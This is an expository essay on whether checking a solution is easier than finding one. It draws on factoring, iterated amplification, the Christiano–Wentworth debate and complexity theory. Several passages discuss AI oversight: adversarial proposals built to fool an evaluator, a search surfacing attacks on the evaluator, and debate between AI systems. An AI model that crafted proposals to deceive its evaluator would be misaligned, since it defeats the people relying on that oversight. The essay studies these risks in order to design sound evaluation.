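# Finding the flaw in a candidate solution as a search problem

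## Background: proposing an answer and evaluating it

Work on a hard problem usually has two parts, coming up with a possible answer and deciding whether to believe it. The same person may do both. A possible answer, such as a mathematical proof, a computer program, a bridge design or a company plan, is a *proposal*, or *candidate*, while nobody yet knows whether it is correct. A *flaw* is anything that makes a proposal fail to meet its standard, such as an invalid step in a proof or an input that crashes a program. Many people who think about problem solving, including researchers who study how humans could supervise very capable AI systems, rely on the *finding-checking asymmetry*, the idea that checking a solution takes much less work than finding one.

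Factoring is the usual example. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is so hard that RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty. In September 2026 the programmer Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number from an old list of public challenges, with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two 135-digit factors, so anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. The schoolbook method takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The last three digits also allow a partial check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also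 ends in 391.

The test does not require knowing where the factors came from. Earlier the same month, an engineer, Eric Lu, had posted a 130-digit divisor of another challenge number, RSA-260, and explained almost nothing about the method beyond a remark, possibly a joke, about pencil and paper. Hall (2026) pointed out in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that confirming the result still took only a single division.

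### Splitting a hard question among many people

Schemes that try to build hard thinking out of many small pieces of easy thinking rely heavily on the asymmetry. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research organisation that worked on such schemes, introduces them with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could answer many more if, during that time, you could hand tasks to 100 copies of yourself. The copies are as able and motivated as you are, and each has 15 minutes by its own clock, but they run so fast that their answers come back to you at once. The thought experiment then gives each copy 100 copies of its own.

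The total amount of thinking grows quickly with each layer of assistants. It is about 25 hours with one layer, about 2,500 hours with two, and roughly 29 years with three, though no one thinks for longer than 15 minutes. *Amplification* is the general name for answering a hard question by letting a person or a model split it among many helpers who each do a small piece.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), described an idealised version in 2016. Imagine a person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this arrangement HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it defines what a person would conclude given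 far more time to reflect than anyone has.

Iterated amplification is a training method that aims to approximate a tree of questions and subquestions. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah, an alignment researcher, explains it with made-up scores. A fast model trained to imitate a person at capability level five reaches only level four. When a person splits questions among many copies of that model, the combined system is slow but reaches level eight. A new fast model trained to imitate that system reaches level seven, and the process repeats. Each round adds a layer to the tree that the model imitates.

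Whether this can work depends on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the claim that hard thinking can be broken into small pieces, each done with little context. Shah says that every answer in the tree must follow from the answers directly below it plus a short bit of human reasoning. Shah's example of a task where such a tree might fail is solving the last problem in a differential geometry textbook, using people who have never studied the subject and have ten minutes each, too little time to read the book. It is unclear whether a large enough tree of them could still solve the problem by passing around definitions and partial results. Ought set out to test the hypothesis on groups of people.

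### Answers that arrive without steps

A student who solves the textbook problem at least works in stages that other people can see. Shah has also raised a more awkward case, which Rafael Harth quotes in *Intuition*, part of a series of essays on factored cognition. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could hear a difficult problem and immediately have the answer. When asked for his method, he would say that he had wondered what the answer should be, seen that it should be a continued fraction, and then wondered which one. Shah comments that this does not sound very decomposable and seems to need "magic flashes of intuition".

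The forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* reproduces the puzzle behind the anecdote. A street has *n* houses, numbered in order from 1. For one of them, house *x*, the house numbers on its left add up to the same total as those on its right. The task is to find *n* and *x*, given that the street has more than 50 houses but fewer than 500.

Setting the two sums equal and tidying up gives *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Now write *m* for 2*n* + 1 and *y* for 2*x*, and the condition becomes

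*m*² − 2*y*² = 1.

So *m*/*y* must be a fraction very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))), which repeats the same pattern for ever, gives good approximations to that root. Cutting it off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on, and every second fraction, beginning with 3/2, satisfies the equation. The fraction 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, the only answer in the required range. The other fractions that satisfy it solve the same puzzle for shorter and longer streets, so one continued fraction solves the whole class of problems.

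The continued fraction looks reasonable once the algebra is written out, but Ramanujan's account contains no algebra. A person at the top of a tree of helpers, with 15 minutes and without Ramanujan's flash of insight, would have to think of a useful subquestion to delegate. "Which continued fraction?" is useful only to someone who already has most of that insight.

Harth doubts that intuition is a special kind of thinking. People catch balls without knowing how they calculate where to run, and the answer to a small multiplication comes to mind in the same way. Harth thinks people speak of intuition when they cannot explain a result afterwards, and that nearly all the steps of all thinking are hidden. Harth borrows the term "primitives" for operations that a brain carries out without revealing the steps. A chess professional has primitives for judging positions, and Ramanujan had some remarkable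 ones for number theory.

This explains the example, but the difficulty remains or gets worse. A tree of helpers cannot break a primitive into parts, so it must either use the primitives its members already have or help them acquire new ones. New primitives mostly come from talent and long experience, and a helper who works for 15 minutes cannot gain that experience. Harth accepts that a scheme could start with an expert as its human, but thinks the expert's stock of primitives could not grow much after that.

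### Letting the insight propose

There is a way round this that does not require anyone to take the flash of insight apart. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubts that explicit, verbal reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results, but accepts that such reasoning is good enough to verify them. Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of the claims correct. So the insight can stay opaque as long as all it does is propose. The system then has a *proposer*, which produces candidates by whatever means, and an *evaluator*, which accepts or rejects them and whose work is made of small steps that people can follow. (The historical record is slightly less encouraging than it looks, since mathematicians studied the notebooks for decades. That the proofs exist does not mean they were easy to find.)

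The alignment researcher William Saunders described this split in *Amplification Discussion Notes* (2018), a summary of an online conversation with Christiano, the computer engineer Wei Dai and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought. A task that needs creativity becomes two tasks, generating solutions and then evaluating them. For generating solutions, Christiano suggested imitating the ways people come up with ideas, such as recalling a random example or finding an analogy to a known one. The model should learn the whole range of ideas people might have, rather than the ten or so proposals someone happens to have collected. If samples are hard to obtain, one could instead show the system some successful designs and ask it for a procedure that would produce more.

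Saunders asked whether a safe system would need proposals that resemble human ones, or whether the evaluator could become good enough to handle proposals from any source, including a blind search through every possibility. Christiano replied, "I don't see a good way to avoid solving secure X-evaluation anyway," where X-evaluation means testing whether a solution has some property X, such as doing no harm. Human-like sampling makes a harmful proposal less likely, but neither it nor human creativity rules one out, and a trustworthy human-like proposer will not always be available. In a related exchange, Christiano conceded that proposing by brute force, or by sampling from the ideas people would have, only reduces the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of securely evaluating whether a solution is good.

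That reduction is useful, but it requires a very accurate evaluator. An evaluator's *false acceptance rate* is the share of flawed proposals that it passes as sound. Suppose this rate is one in a million. If the proposer is a gifted person whose ideas are right one time in a hundred, the evaluator will wrongly accept about one flawed proposal for every ten thousand good ones. If the proposer is a blind search that turns up a billion flawed candidates for each good one, the same evaluator will accept about a thousand flawed proposals for every good one. Christiano also noted that a powerful search may turn up a proposal that works as an attack on the evaluator, and an average rate doesn't predict how the evaluator will perform in that case. He hoped that the evaluating process could be much larger than the search it has to judge.

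Wei Dai thought that blind search would fail before any of this mattered, because the computation it needs would grow exponentially. Each digit added to a candidate multiplies the number of candidates by ten. There are 9 × 10¹³⁴ numbers as long as one of Weis's factors, and no computer could try them all. Weis needed only 30 GPU-years because the run used existing factoring software, which has a great deal of number theory built into it. Wei Dai concluded that amplification by brute force would not work at all in practice on a question that needs creative insight, and that a version limited to the search methods people can spell out might lose to AI systems that develop their own.

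Christiano told another participant in these discussions, in reply to complaints about speed, that nobody has to run the whole tree. During training, only a few people or models work at any one time, and the latest fast model does the work of everything below them, so the size of the tree mainly affects the number of rounds. With 100 assistants per person, 68 layers, and so about 68 rounds, would be enough to cover every 135-digit number. But the model from the last round would have to name the right factor in one quick step, and if models could learn to do that, factoring would not be hard. Christiano did say that the pace would depend on what the underlying model can learn. For problems like this one, Wei Dai's objection seems right, and the proposer needs real insight of its own, whether from a talented person or from a trained network that nobody can interpret.

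Trust in the answer then has to come from the evaluator. Christiano had some grounds for thinking that the evaluator's work could be divided up. He argued that if people can formalise something, they can also pass it around among many short-lived workers, and that intuition is mainly a faster way to reach conclusions that formal reasoning would also reach. He would have applied the same split even to unfamiliar concepts. For example, one could look for a notion of "elegance" that helps in the search for proofs by trying many candidate notions and scoring each by how well it separates promising lines of inquiry from dead ends. Stuhlmüller was less sure that people could tell whether they were content to reason with a concept very different from any of their own.

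Saunders asked how an evaluator would discover that a design has harmful side effects. Christiano wanted the evaluator to know of any harm that the designing process knows of. He considered a harm unknown to both an honest mistake, which a well-meaning human assistant might also make. Saunders left open how bad such mistakes could be.

Flaws are easy to find in factoring because one multiplication exposes any of them. The house puzzle is harder to check in full. We can confirm the single answer by calculating that 204² and 288 × 289/2 are both 41,616. But the continued fraction is supposed to cover every street, so a missing solution would also be a flaw. Checking the listed solutions one by one would never reveal a gap between them; someone has to think of an argument that rules gaps out. A new drug or piece of software doesn't even provide an equation to start from. An evaluator can investigate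 a particular side effect if someone points to it, but otherwise must decide how to search without knowing where to look or whether there is anything to find.

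## The argument that evaluation is a search for flaws

The gap in the house puzzle and the unknown side effect of a drug are examples of a general objection to the finding-checking asymmetry. The steps of the objection are numbered below.

1. A proposal is good if and only if it has no flaw.
2. To establish that a proposal is good, an evaluator therefore has to rule out every possible flaw.
3. Nobody tells the evaluator where a flaw lies, or whether there is one.
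4. Finding a flaw can take as much insight as finding a solution.
5. So evaluating a proposal costs as much as coming up with it, and the asymmetry disappears.

Premise 1 is easier to work with in symbols. Write *y* for the proposal and *z* for anything that might be wrong with it. Then

*y* is good if and only if no *z* is a flaw in *y*.

If *y* is a program, *z* could be any input. If *y* is a bridge, *z* could be any combination of load, wind and rust. *Flaw search* means looking for such a *z* without knowing where it is or whether it exists. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) uses a condition of this form for programs that translate one problem into another. The original and the translation must have the same answer on every input.

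Evaluation becomes hard when there are a great many possible *z* and no single test covers them all. Premise 1 alone does not make it hard, because the premise also holds for RSA-896, where a single multiplication rules out every flaw.

### One formula and three jobs

The claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards takes some curiosity and a few minutes of arithmetic to propose. The first ten values, 41, 43, 47, 53, 61, 71, 83, 97, 113 and 131, are all prime, which is unusual for a formula.

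The claim is false, and the plain way to find that out is to keep going. The values for *n* = 0 to 39 are all prime, so a patient tester sees forty successes before the first failure, at *n* = 40. A lazier tester who looks only for small divisors will never see a failure, because no value of the formula, however large *n* is, has a prime factor below 41. (If a prime *p* below 41 divided the value at some *n*, it would also divide the value at the remainder when *n* is divided by *p*. That remainder is less than 40, and the value there is a prime no smaller than 41.)

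A little insight makes the search much shorter. When *n* = 41, all three terms of *n*² + *n* + 41 are multiples of 41, so their sum is too. Someone who sees this doesn't need to test any values, and can rule out *n*² + *n* + 17 in the same way, using *n* = 17.

Confirming the flaw is a separate task. Once someone has suggested *n* = 40, we can calculate that 1,600 + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41 without knowing why they tried 40.

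Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "checking" both for finding a flaw and for confirming it. Finding the flaw is itself a small discovery, since the evaluator has to produce a *z*, much as the proposer had to produce a *y*. The *z* is then easy to check. The asymmetry therefore holds in this example, because confirming 40 is easier than finding it, but that doesn't help an evaluator who has the formula and has never thought of 40.

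The formula also shows that it can be possible to rule out every flaw without a search. For any whole number *n*, *n*² + *n* + 41 is odd, because *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), which is even since one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, and adding 41 to an even number gives an odd one. This short argument rules out infinitely many possible counterexamples. Premise 2 is correct that the evaluator must exclude them all, but how hard this is depends on whether such an argument exists and whether anyone can find it.

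### How much the premises support

Premise 4 is that finding a flaw *can* take as much insight as finding a solution. At most, it follows that evaluation sometimes takes a lot of effort. Step 5 is the stronger claim that evaluation in general takes as much effort as generation. That would require a premise that flaws are always, or nearly always, that hard to find, and RSA-896 is enough to refute such a premise.

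Checking a solution is clearly not always easier than producing one. The AI researcher Jason Wei is enthusiastic about the asymmetry between solving and checking, but his *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also lists tasks that lack it. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make. Checking every fact in an essay might take longer than writing it, and anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

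Wei writes that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, yet any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether some odd sequence of requests would let a stranger read private messages. Whether the site is easy to check therefore depends on which *z* we include, and Wei's example counts as easy because it leaves out security holes.

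### An argument about programs that halt

The best-known exchange on this question began in December 2022 with *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people had learned from a biased sample of problems that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Many of them know the idea from the P versus NP question, which asks, roughly, whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. That question concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's point was that people had learned that checking is easier than finding among those problems, which is a much weaker claim than that it is easier in general.

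Wentworth then gave a counterexample. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running for ever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can just print "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. This can be hard to determine even for a short program, such as one that tries *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first value of *n*² + *n* + 41 that isn't prime. That program halts if and only if the claim about primes has a flaw, so anyone who wants to know whether it halts must search for the flaw or wait for the program to do it.

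Several commenters complained that the two tasks in the example don't match. The proposer has to write one halting program of their own choosing, while the evaluator needs a method that works on any program. One commenter pointed out that to make the tasks match, we would have to ask the proposer for every program that halts, which nobody can produce either. The same commenter suggested a better example. Multiplying two primes is easy, but given only the product, it is very hard to tell that it has exactly two prime factors, because you would have to factor it. This time the difficulty concerns a single number, though the check becomes easy if the person who did the multiplication also provides the primes. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, accepts that cryptography supplies such exceptions, but says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the real question is whether the asymmetry fails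 for the things we are interested in.

Christiano's reply to the post began with examples from everyday work. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and people can tell that a piece of software is useful to them without being able to write it. The halting example seemed to Christiano to rest on borderline cases, and a pile of sand would have made the same point. Someone asked for a pile more than 6 inches tall can make one of 12 inches. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the evaluator can instead ask, "could you make it taller?"

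An evaluator can send back programs in the same way. Christiano's example was a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and stops if it finds one. Whether it halts is a deep question about the foundations of mathematics, and someone who only wanted a program that halts can ask for another. This reply targets premise 2. An evaluator has to rule out every flaw in a proposal before accepting it, but doesn't have to reach a verdict on every proposal.

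### Adversaries and confirmed flaws

Wentworth thought verification was hard mainly because the verifier must work for any input, not because some cases are borderline. This matters most when an adversary, possibly only an implicit one, chooses the input. Asking for another try when a proposal looks borderline is then less promising, because the adversary is looking for a proposal that fools the evaluator into thinking it is *not* borderline.

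The prime formula also illustrates this. Suppose an evaluator has learned from the failure at 40 and now tests the first fifty values of any such formula. An adversary can offer *n*² − 79*n* + 1,601, which gives primes for every *n* from 0 to 79. It is the old formula with *n* − 40 in place of *n*, so it first fails at 80. The evaluator's test is quick and leaves no borderline cases, but the new formula passes it.

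Wentworth argued that the everyday examples also come from a biased sample, because people mostly delegate work that is easy to verify. Reviewing is easier than writing only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing a problem in a paper carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Fraud is easier to catch than to commit only as long as nobody expects investigators to catch most of it. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

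Christiano answered that if an error in a paper carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. That seems a fair correction, since writing and evaluating should be compared under the same standard. On fraud, Christiano said that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching it. This disputes premises 1 and 2 together, because an evaluator with that aim no longer has to exclude every flaw. This approach works best where the proposer fears punishment and the damage is limited. It works less well against honest mistakes, which the chance of getting caught does not deter, and where a single missed flaw could be fatal.

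Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, almost entirely because the attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to cover everything. But Christiano argued that the asymmetry can be applied a second time, since it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole and quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. AI systems could help oversee other AI systems, leaving people the easier job of checking such claims. Christiano wrote that if Wentworth wanted to show that security is fundamentally hard to verify, a more interesting example would be software with a vulnerability whose existence is really hard to confirm.

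Christiano's reply disputes premise 3. Somebody may well tell the evaluator where the flaw is, and arrangements such as debate, in which rival systems point out each other's errors, try to make sure that somebody does. For *n*² − 79*n* + 1,601, a helper only has to mention 80, and we can confirm that 6,400 − 6,320 + 1,601 is 1,681, which is 41² and therefore not prime. But the helper still has to find the 80, so the reply moves the search to someone else without reducing the work it takes.

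Another commenter considered a loop in which an AI system reports a specific problem, people fix it, and the system looks for the next one. The commenter doubted that this would ever let us know that the code does exactly what we want. The prime formula shows how the loop can go wrong. If the system reports that the formula fails at 40, we might amend the claim to "always prime, except at 40". The system can then report 41, where the value is 41 × 43, then 44, then 49, and so on without end, because the formula fails at every positive multiple of 41. If we instead amend the claim to "prime for *n* from 0 to 39", we can verify it with forty tests. Each reported flaw was easy to confirm in both cases, but the loop ended only in the second, where the amended claim left finitely many things to check. Christiano did not answer this comment. Where no such change is available, an evaluator who hears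 of no more flaws still needs a reason to think that the helper would have found any that remained.

### Flaws that nobody can confirm

When asked for an example, Wentworth answered that we shouldn't expect to have one: "Conditional on such counterexamples existing, I would usually expect to not notice them." Wentworth added that a real counterexample would also be hard to recognise as one when somebody did present it, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that they are rare. This defends premise 3 by casting doubt on the help that Christiano was counting on, because pointing out an alleged flaw does little good if the evaluator cannot confirm it.

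An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence could be. Suppose we start with even odds on whether hard-to-confirm flaws are common or don't exist, and that if they were common, we would still have only a 10% chance of ever having recognised one. Having seen none moves the odds only to 10 to 9 in favour of their not existing. If a deliberate search would find one 90% of the time when they are common, finding none would move even odds to 10 to 1. The argument therefore depends heavily on how hard anyone has looked for such flaws.

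Christiano finished by suggesting ways to look for flaws that are hard to recognise. They need not be impossible to recognise, because the question is whether confirming is hard relative to generating. One can look for flaws that take 1, 10 or 100 hours to recognise after someone points them out, or flaws that only an expert can follow. One can also ask people to construct such cases, or ask whether they believe they could. Another option is to work in fields where a disputed claim can be tested directly. Christiano noted that if Alice claims to have found a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still prove her point by breaking into the system.

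The Underhanded C Contest, which invites programmers to write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful, offered some evidence. Christiano had looked at some results and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is a useful test of the claim because the entrants were trying to deceive. But the sample favours the claim, because judges must be able to appreciate the trick and its author is happy to explain it, so an attack that takes a hundred hours to follow would be unlikely to do well.

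Wentworth's own evidence was that juries are unreliable, which suggested that an ordinary person can fail to see a real hole in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer points it out. A commenter replied that courts may explain the criteria badly or jurors may ignore them, and that we would need to know whether juries judge the arguments they hear unreliably, not just whether they get the facts wrong. I would not put much weight on either sample, but the test by demonstration seems right for software. It has no obvious counterpart for a plan whose failure would show up in twenty years.

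### Who has to do the work

Some commenters thought Wentworth had left out part of the proposal. One of them said that verifying a solution means checking a proof of it, where "proof" can loosely include reasoning and citations. In the halting example, the proposer supplies a program without any reason to believe it halts. An evaluator can ask for a proof with the program, and reject any submission whose proof is too hard to check. Premise 2 still holds, but the proposer now has to do most of the work of ruling out flaws.

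Another commenter argued that checking a proof can never be harder than finding one if we are free to choose what counts as a proof. Suppose an algorithm A takes a question and either finds a proof that the answer is yes or reports that there is none. An evaluator can then ignore whatever the proposer sends, run A on the question, and say yes if A finds a proof. The new "proof" is an empty string, and checking it takes as much work as finding a proof of the original kind.

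That limits the effort evaluation takes, but only for an evaluator who has A. No such algorithm exists for the halting problem, and for the house puzzle the nearest thing to A was Ramanujan's own thinking. Solving a problem afresh also shows only whether it has a solution, not whether a particular proposal is one.

### Sending back whatever is unclear

The halting problem shows how much Christiano's request for another try changes the evaluator's task. By Turing's theorem, no evaluator can accept every program that halts and reject every other program. But an evaluator that may reject any program, as long as it never accepts one that runs forever, can use a rule from the comments and accept only programs with no loops and no recursive calls, which are pieces of code that start themselves again. Such programs always halt, so the false acceptance rate is zero, and the evaluator can apply the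 rule in one pass through the program's text.

Turing's halting theorem rests on a construction that affects two kinds of evaluator differently. Let E be an evaluator that always reaches a verdict, accepting a program if it judges that the program will halt and rejecting it otherwise. Let D be a program that runs E on D's own text, then loops forever if E accepts D and halts if E rejects it. If E has to be right about every program, it fails, because either verdict on D is wrong. If E may reject programs that are unclear, it rejects D. D then halts, so E has rejected a good program, but the only loss is that someone must write another.

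The same applies to claims about *n*² + *n* + 41. Suppose an evaluator accepts a general claim only if it comes with an argument. It accepts that the expression is always odd, because *n*² + *n* is always even. It rejects the claim that the expression is always prime, because nobody can supply an argument for it, and the evaluator never has to find the counterexample *n* = 40. Rejecting a flawed proposal does not require finding its flaw, so an evaluator can be safe without doing the search that premises 3 and 4 describe.

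Ordinary websites do something similar. One commenter observed that most of them don't let users enter plain HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They offer a restricted format instead. This excludes plenty of harmless HTML, but people don't much mind.

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's 2024 follow-up about the same disagreement, explained why generating can be easier than verifying. When you generate, you can stay within the part of a field that you understand well, but when you verify, you may have to deal with all sorts of crazy inputs. But an evaluator who is free to reject candidates has the same advantage, because they can reject anything outside the part they understand.

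An evaluator that returns every proposal that is not clear enough to accept will also return good ones. If one good proposal in twenty is clear enough, the proposer needs about twenty good ones to get one accepted, which is tolerable when proposals are easy to produce. If none of the good ones is clear, asking again achieves nothing. An evaluator that rejects everything also has a false acceptance rate of zero, so a low rate alone does not show that an evaluator is useful. Losing good proposals is a particular worry for schemes in which proposals come from intuition, because these schemes separate the proposer from the evaluator precisely because the proposer cannot explain the steps. Such an evaluator would have returned most of Ramanujan's results with a request for proofs.

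An evaluator can also find a proposal clear and be mistaken. Another reader of the follow-up distinguished two kinds of hard-to-verify output. In the first, the reviewer is unsure and can reject the output or ask for an explanation. In the second, the reviewer is sure but has overlooked something. The reader considered only the second kind risky and expected it to be rare with a good reviewer, while admitting that bugs still slip through. It would be more common with an adversary, who would take care to send clear proposals if they knew that unclear ones were sent back. The rule against loops is safe even against an adversary because we can prove that every program it passes eventually stops, but we have no such proof for a design that merely looks fine to a reviewer.

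## How hard flaw search is in complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how much computation problems need, and it has exact versions of several claims in the objection. It measures how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length *n* of its input. An algorithm counts as fast if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, the number of ways to answer *n* yes-or-no questions, is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer.

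Whether a proposal has a flaw is a yes-or-no question. How hard it is to answer depends mostly on how many places a flaw could be and how much work it takes to confirm one.

### Solutions that come with a witness

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines that Meta wants to find a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups to try, and nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying them all. But anyone given a list of 300 names can check it for a flaw, meaning a pair who are not friends, by looking up all 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 pairs.

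The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that a fast algorithm can check. The list of names is a witness that such a group exists. Another question in NP, called SAT, is whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula (an *assignment*) makes the formula true. A fast algorithm for SAT, the friends problem or any of tens of thousands of others would give fast algorithms for all of them. P versus NP is the question of whether such an algorithm exists. It was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow, who believes that P and NP differ, does not expect to live to see a proof.

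### Flaws that come with a witness

Suppose someone at Meta reports that no such group exists. One list of 300 mutual friends would refute the report, but nobody knows of any comparably short evidence that would always confirm a true one. Whether the report is true is a question in coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a witness. Whether a proposed program gives the right output on every input of *n* bits is also in coNP, as long as we can quickly test any single input. The opposite question, whether the program has a flaw, is then in NP.

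Complexity theory supports premise 4. If someone proposes that no assignment makes a given formula true, a flaw in that proposal is an assignment that does. An evaluator who could always find such flaws quickly could therefore solve SAT quickly, and P would equal NP. In the worst case, finding a flaw is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP.

Step 5 still doesn't follow, because coming up with a good proposal may be harder again. Thapen (2025), in *How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP*, studies search problems one level above NP, in which a string counts as a solution only if it has no counterexample. Evaluating one candidate takes one flaw search. Finding a good candidate may take a flaw search for each of a huge number of candidates, and nobody knows a general way to avoid this. (If P equals NP, both tasks have fast algorithms.)

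An evaluator who wants to accept a proposal also needs to know that it has no flaw, and a proof of that could be short or very long. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow observed in 1979 that every formula that is always true can have a short proof only if NP equals coNP, as *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2017) recounts. Whether NP equals coNP is also an open question.

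The length of a proof depends greatly on which steps it may use. By the pigeonhole principle, if 11 pigeons go into 10 holes, two must share a hole. We can write the opposite claim, that every pigeon has a hole to itself, as a formula with 11 × 10 = 110 variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole. Showing that the formula is never true by trying every assignment would take 2¹¹⁰ tests. *Resolution*, a proof system closely related to the methods that many automated provers use, works with clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". Its main rule infers "*A* or *B*" from "*A* or *p*" and "*B* or not *p*". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. *Frege systems*, which resemble textbook logic and allow any logical formula as a line, have proofs of the principle whose length grows only as a fixed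 power of the number of holes.

So with a few hundred pigeons, the task is hopeless for an evaluator limited to resolution but manageable for one who may use richer formulas. Nobody has found a true formula whose Frege proofs must also become very long. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) lists finding one as a major open problem, although researchers have proved exponential lower bounds for several non-classical logics.

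### Flaws that need a search of their own

A circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that computes an output from bits. Suppose an engineer proposes a circuit with 500 gates and says that no smaller circuit does the same job. An alleged flaw would be a circuit with 499 gates. To confirm it, we have to know that the two circuits agree on every input, and with 100 input bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. In symbols, a circuit *y* is the smallest if and only if

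for every smaller circuit *z*, there is an input *w* on which *y* and *z* disagree.

When "for every" and "there is" alternate, theorists call them *alternating quantifiers*. Each further alternation leads to a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy, which has NP and coNP at the bottom.

This is a concrete version of the hard-to-confirm flaws that Wentworth worried about. Christiano's remedy, having a helper name the flaw, handles only one quantifier. If the helper offers a false *z*, someone else has to name the *w* that exposes it. An exchange with a fixed number of turns corresponds to a fixed level of the hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow with the input, the exchange corresponds to PSPACE, a larger class that theorists use to analyse debate between AI systems.

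If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P. A fast algorithm could answer the innermost question, "is there a *w*?", making it a quick check. The same method could then eliminate the next quantifier out.

### Searches with no limit

In all these examples, the possible flaws are finite in number and limited in length. Flaws in the claim that a program never halts have no such limit. A flaw in this claim is a number of steps after which the program stops, and we can confirm it by running the program for that many steps. But Turing's theorem implies that no general method can compute in advance how many steps we would need to check.

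Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, put the discovery of proofs in this category. For axioms strong enough to cover ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. A proof refutes the claim that a statement has none and is easy to check, but the search for one has no upper limit. If we ask only whether a statement has a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of the statement's length, the question is in NP.

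Some unlimited searches also have flaws that are hard to confirm. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. A number whose sequence returned to itself without passing through 1 would be a counterexample that is easy to confirm. A number whose sequence grew forever would also be a counterexample, but confirming it would require a proof, however much of the sequence was calculated.

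### Alternating between a proposer and a flaw finder

Programming researchers have a practical method for finding a proposal that has no flaw, called counterexample-guided synthesis. It works as follows.

1. Start with an empty list of test inputs.
2. The proposer finds a candidate that is right on every input in the list.
3. The flaw finder searches all possible inputs for one on which the candidate is wrong.
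4. If it finds one, add that input to the list and return to step 2. If it can show that there is none, accept the candidate.

Suppose we want a program that outputs the larger of two numbers *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 255. A run could go like this.

| Round | Candidate | Input found (*x*, *y*) | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | *y* | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
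| 3 | *x* + *y* | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | if *x* ≥ 1 then *x*, otherwise *y* | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | if *x* ≥ *y* then *x*, otherwise *y* | none | | |

The proposer only needs a candidate that is right on the pairs where earlier candidates failed, not on all 65,536. After three failures it needs one that is right on those three pairs, and each further failure adds one more pair. The method thus breaks a question of the form "is there a program that is right on every input?" into a series of simpler searches. It always ends if there are finitely many candidates or inputs, because each round rules out a candidate and adds a new input, but the number of rounds can be enormous.

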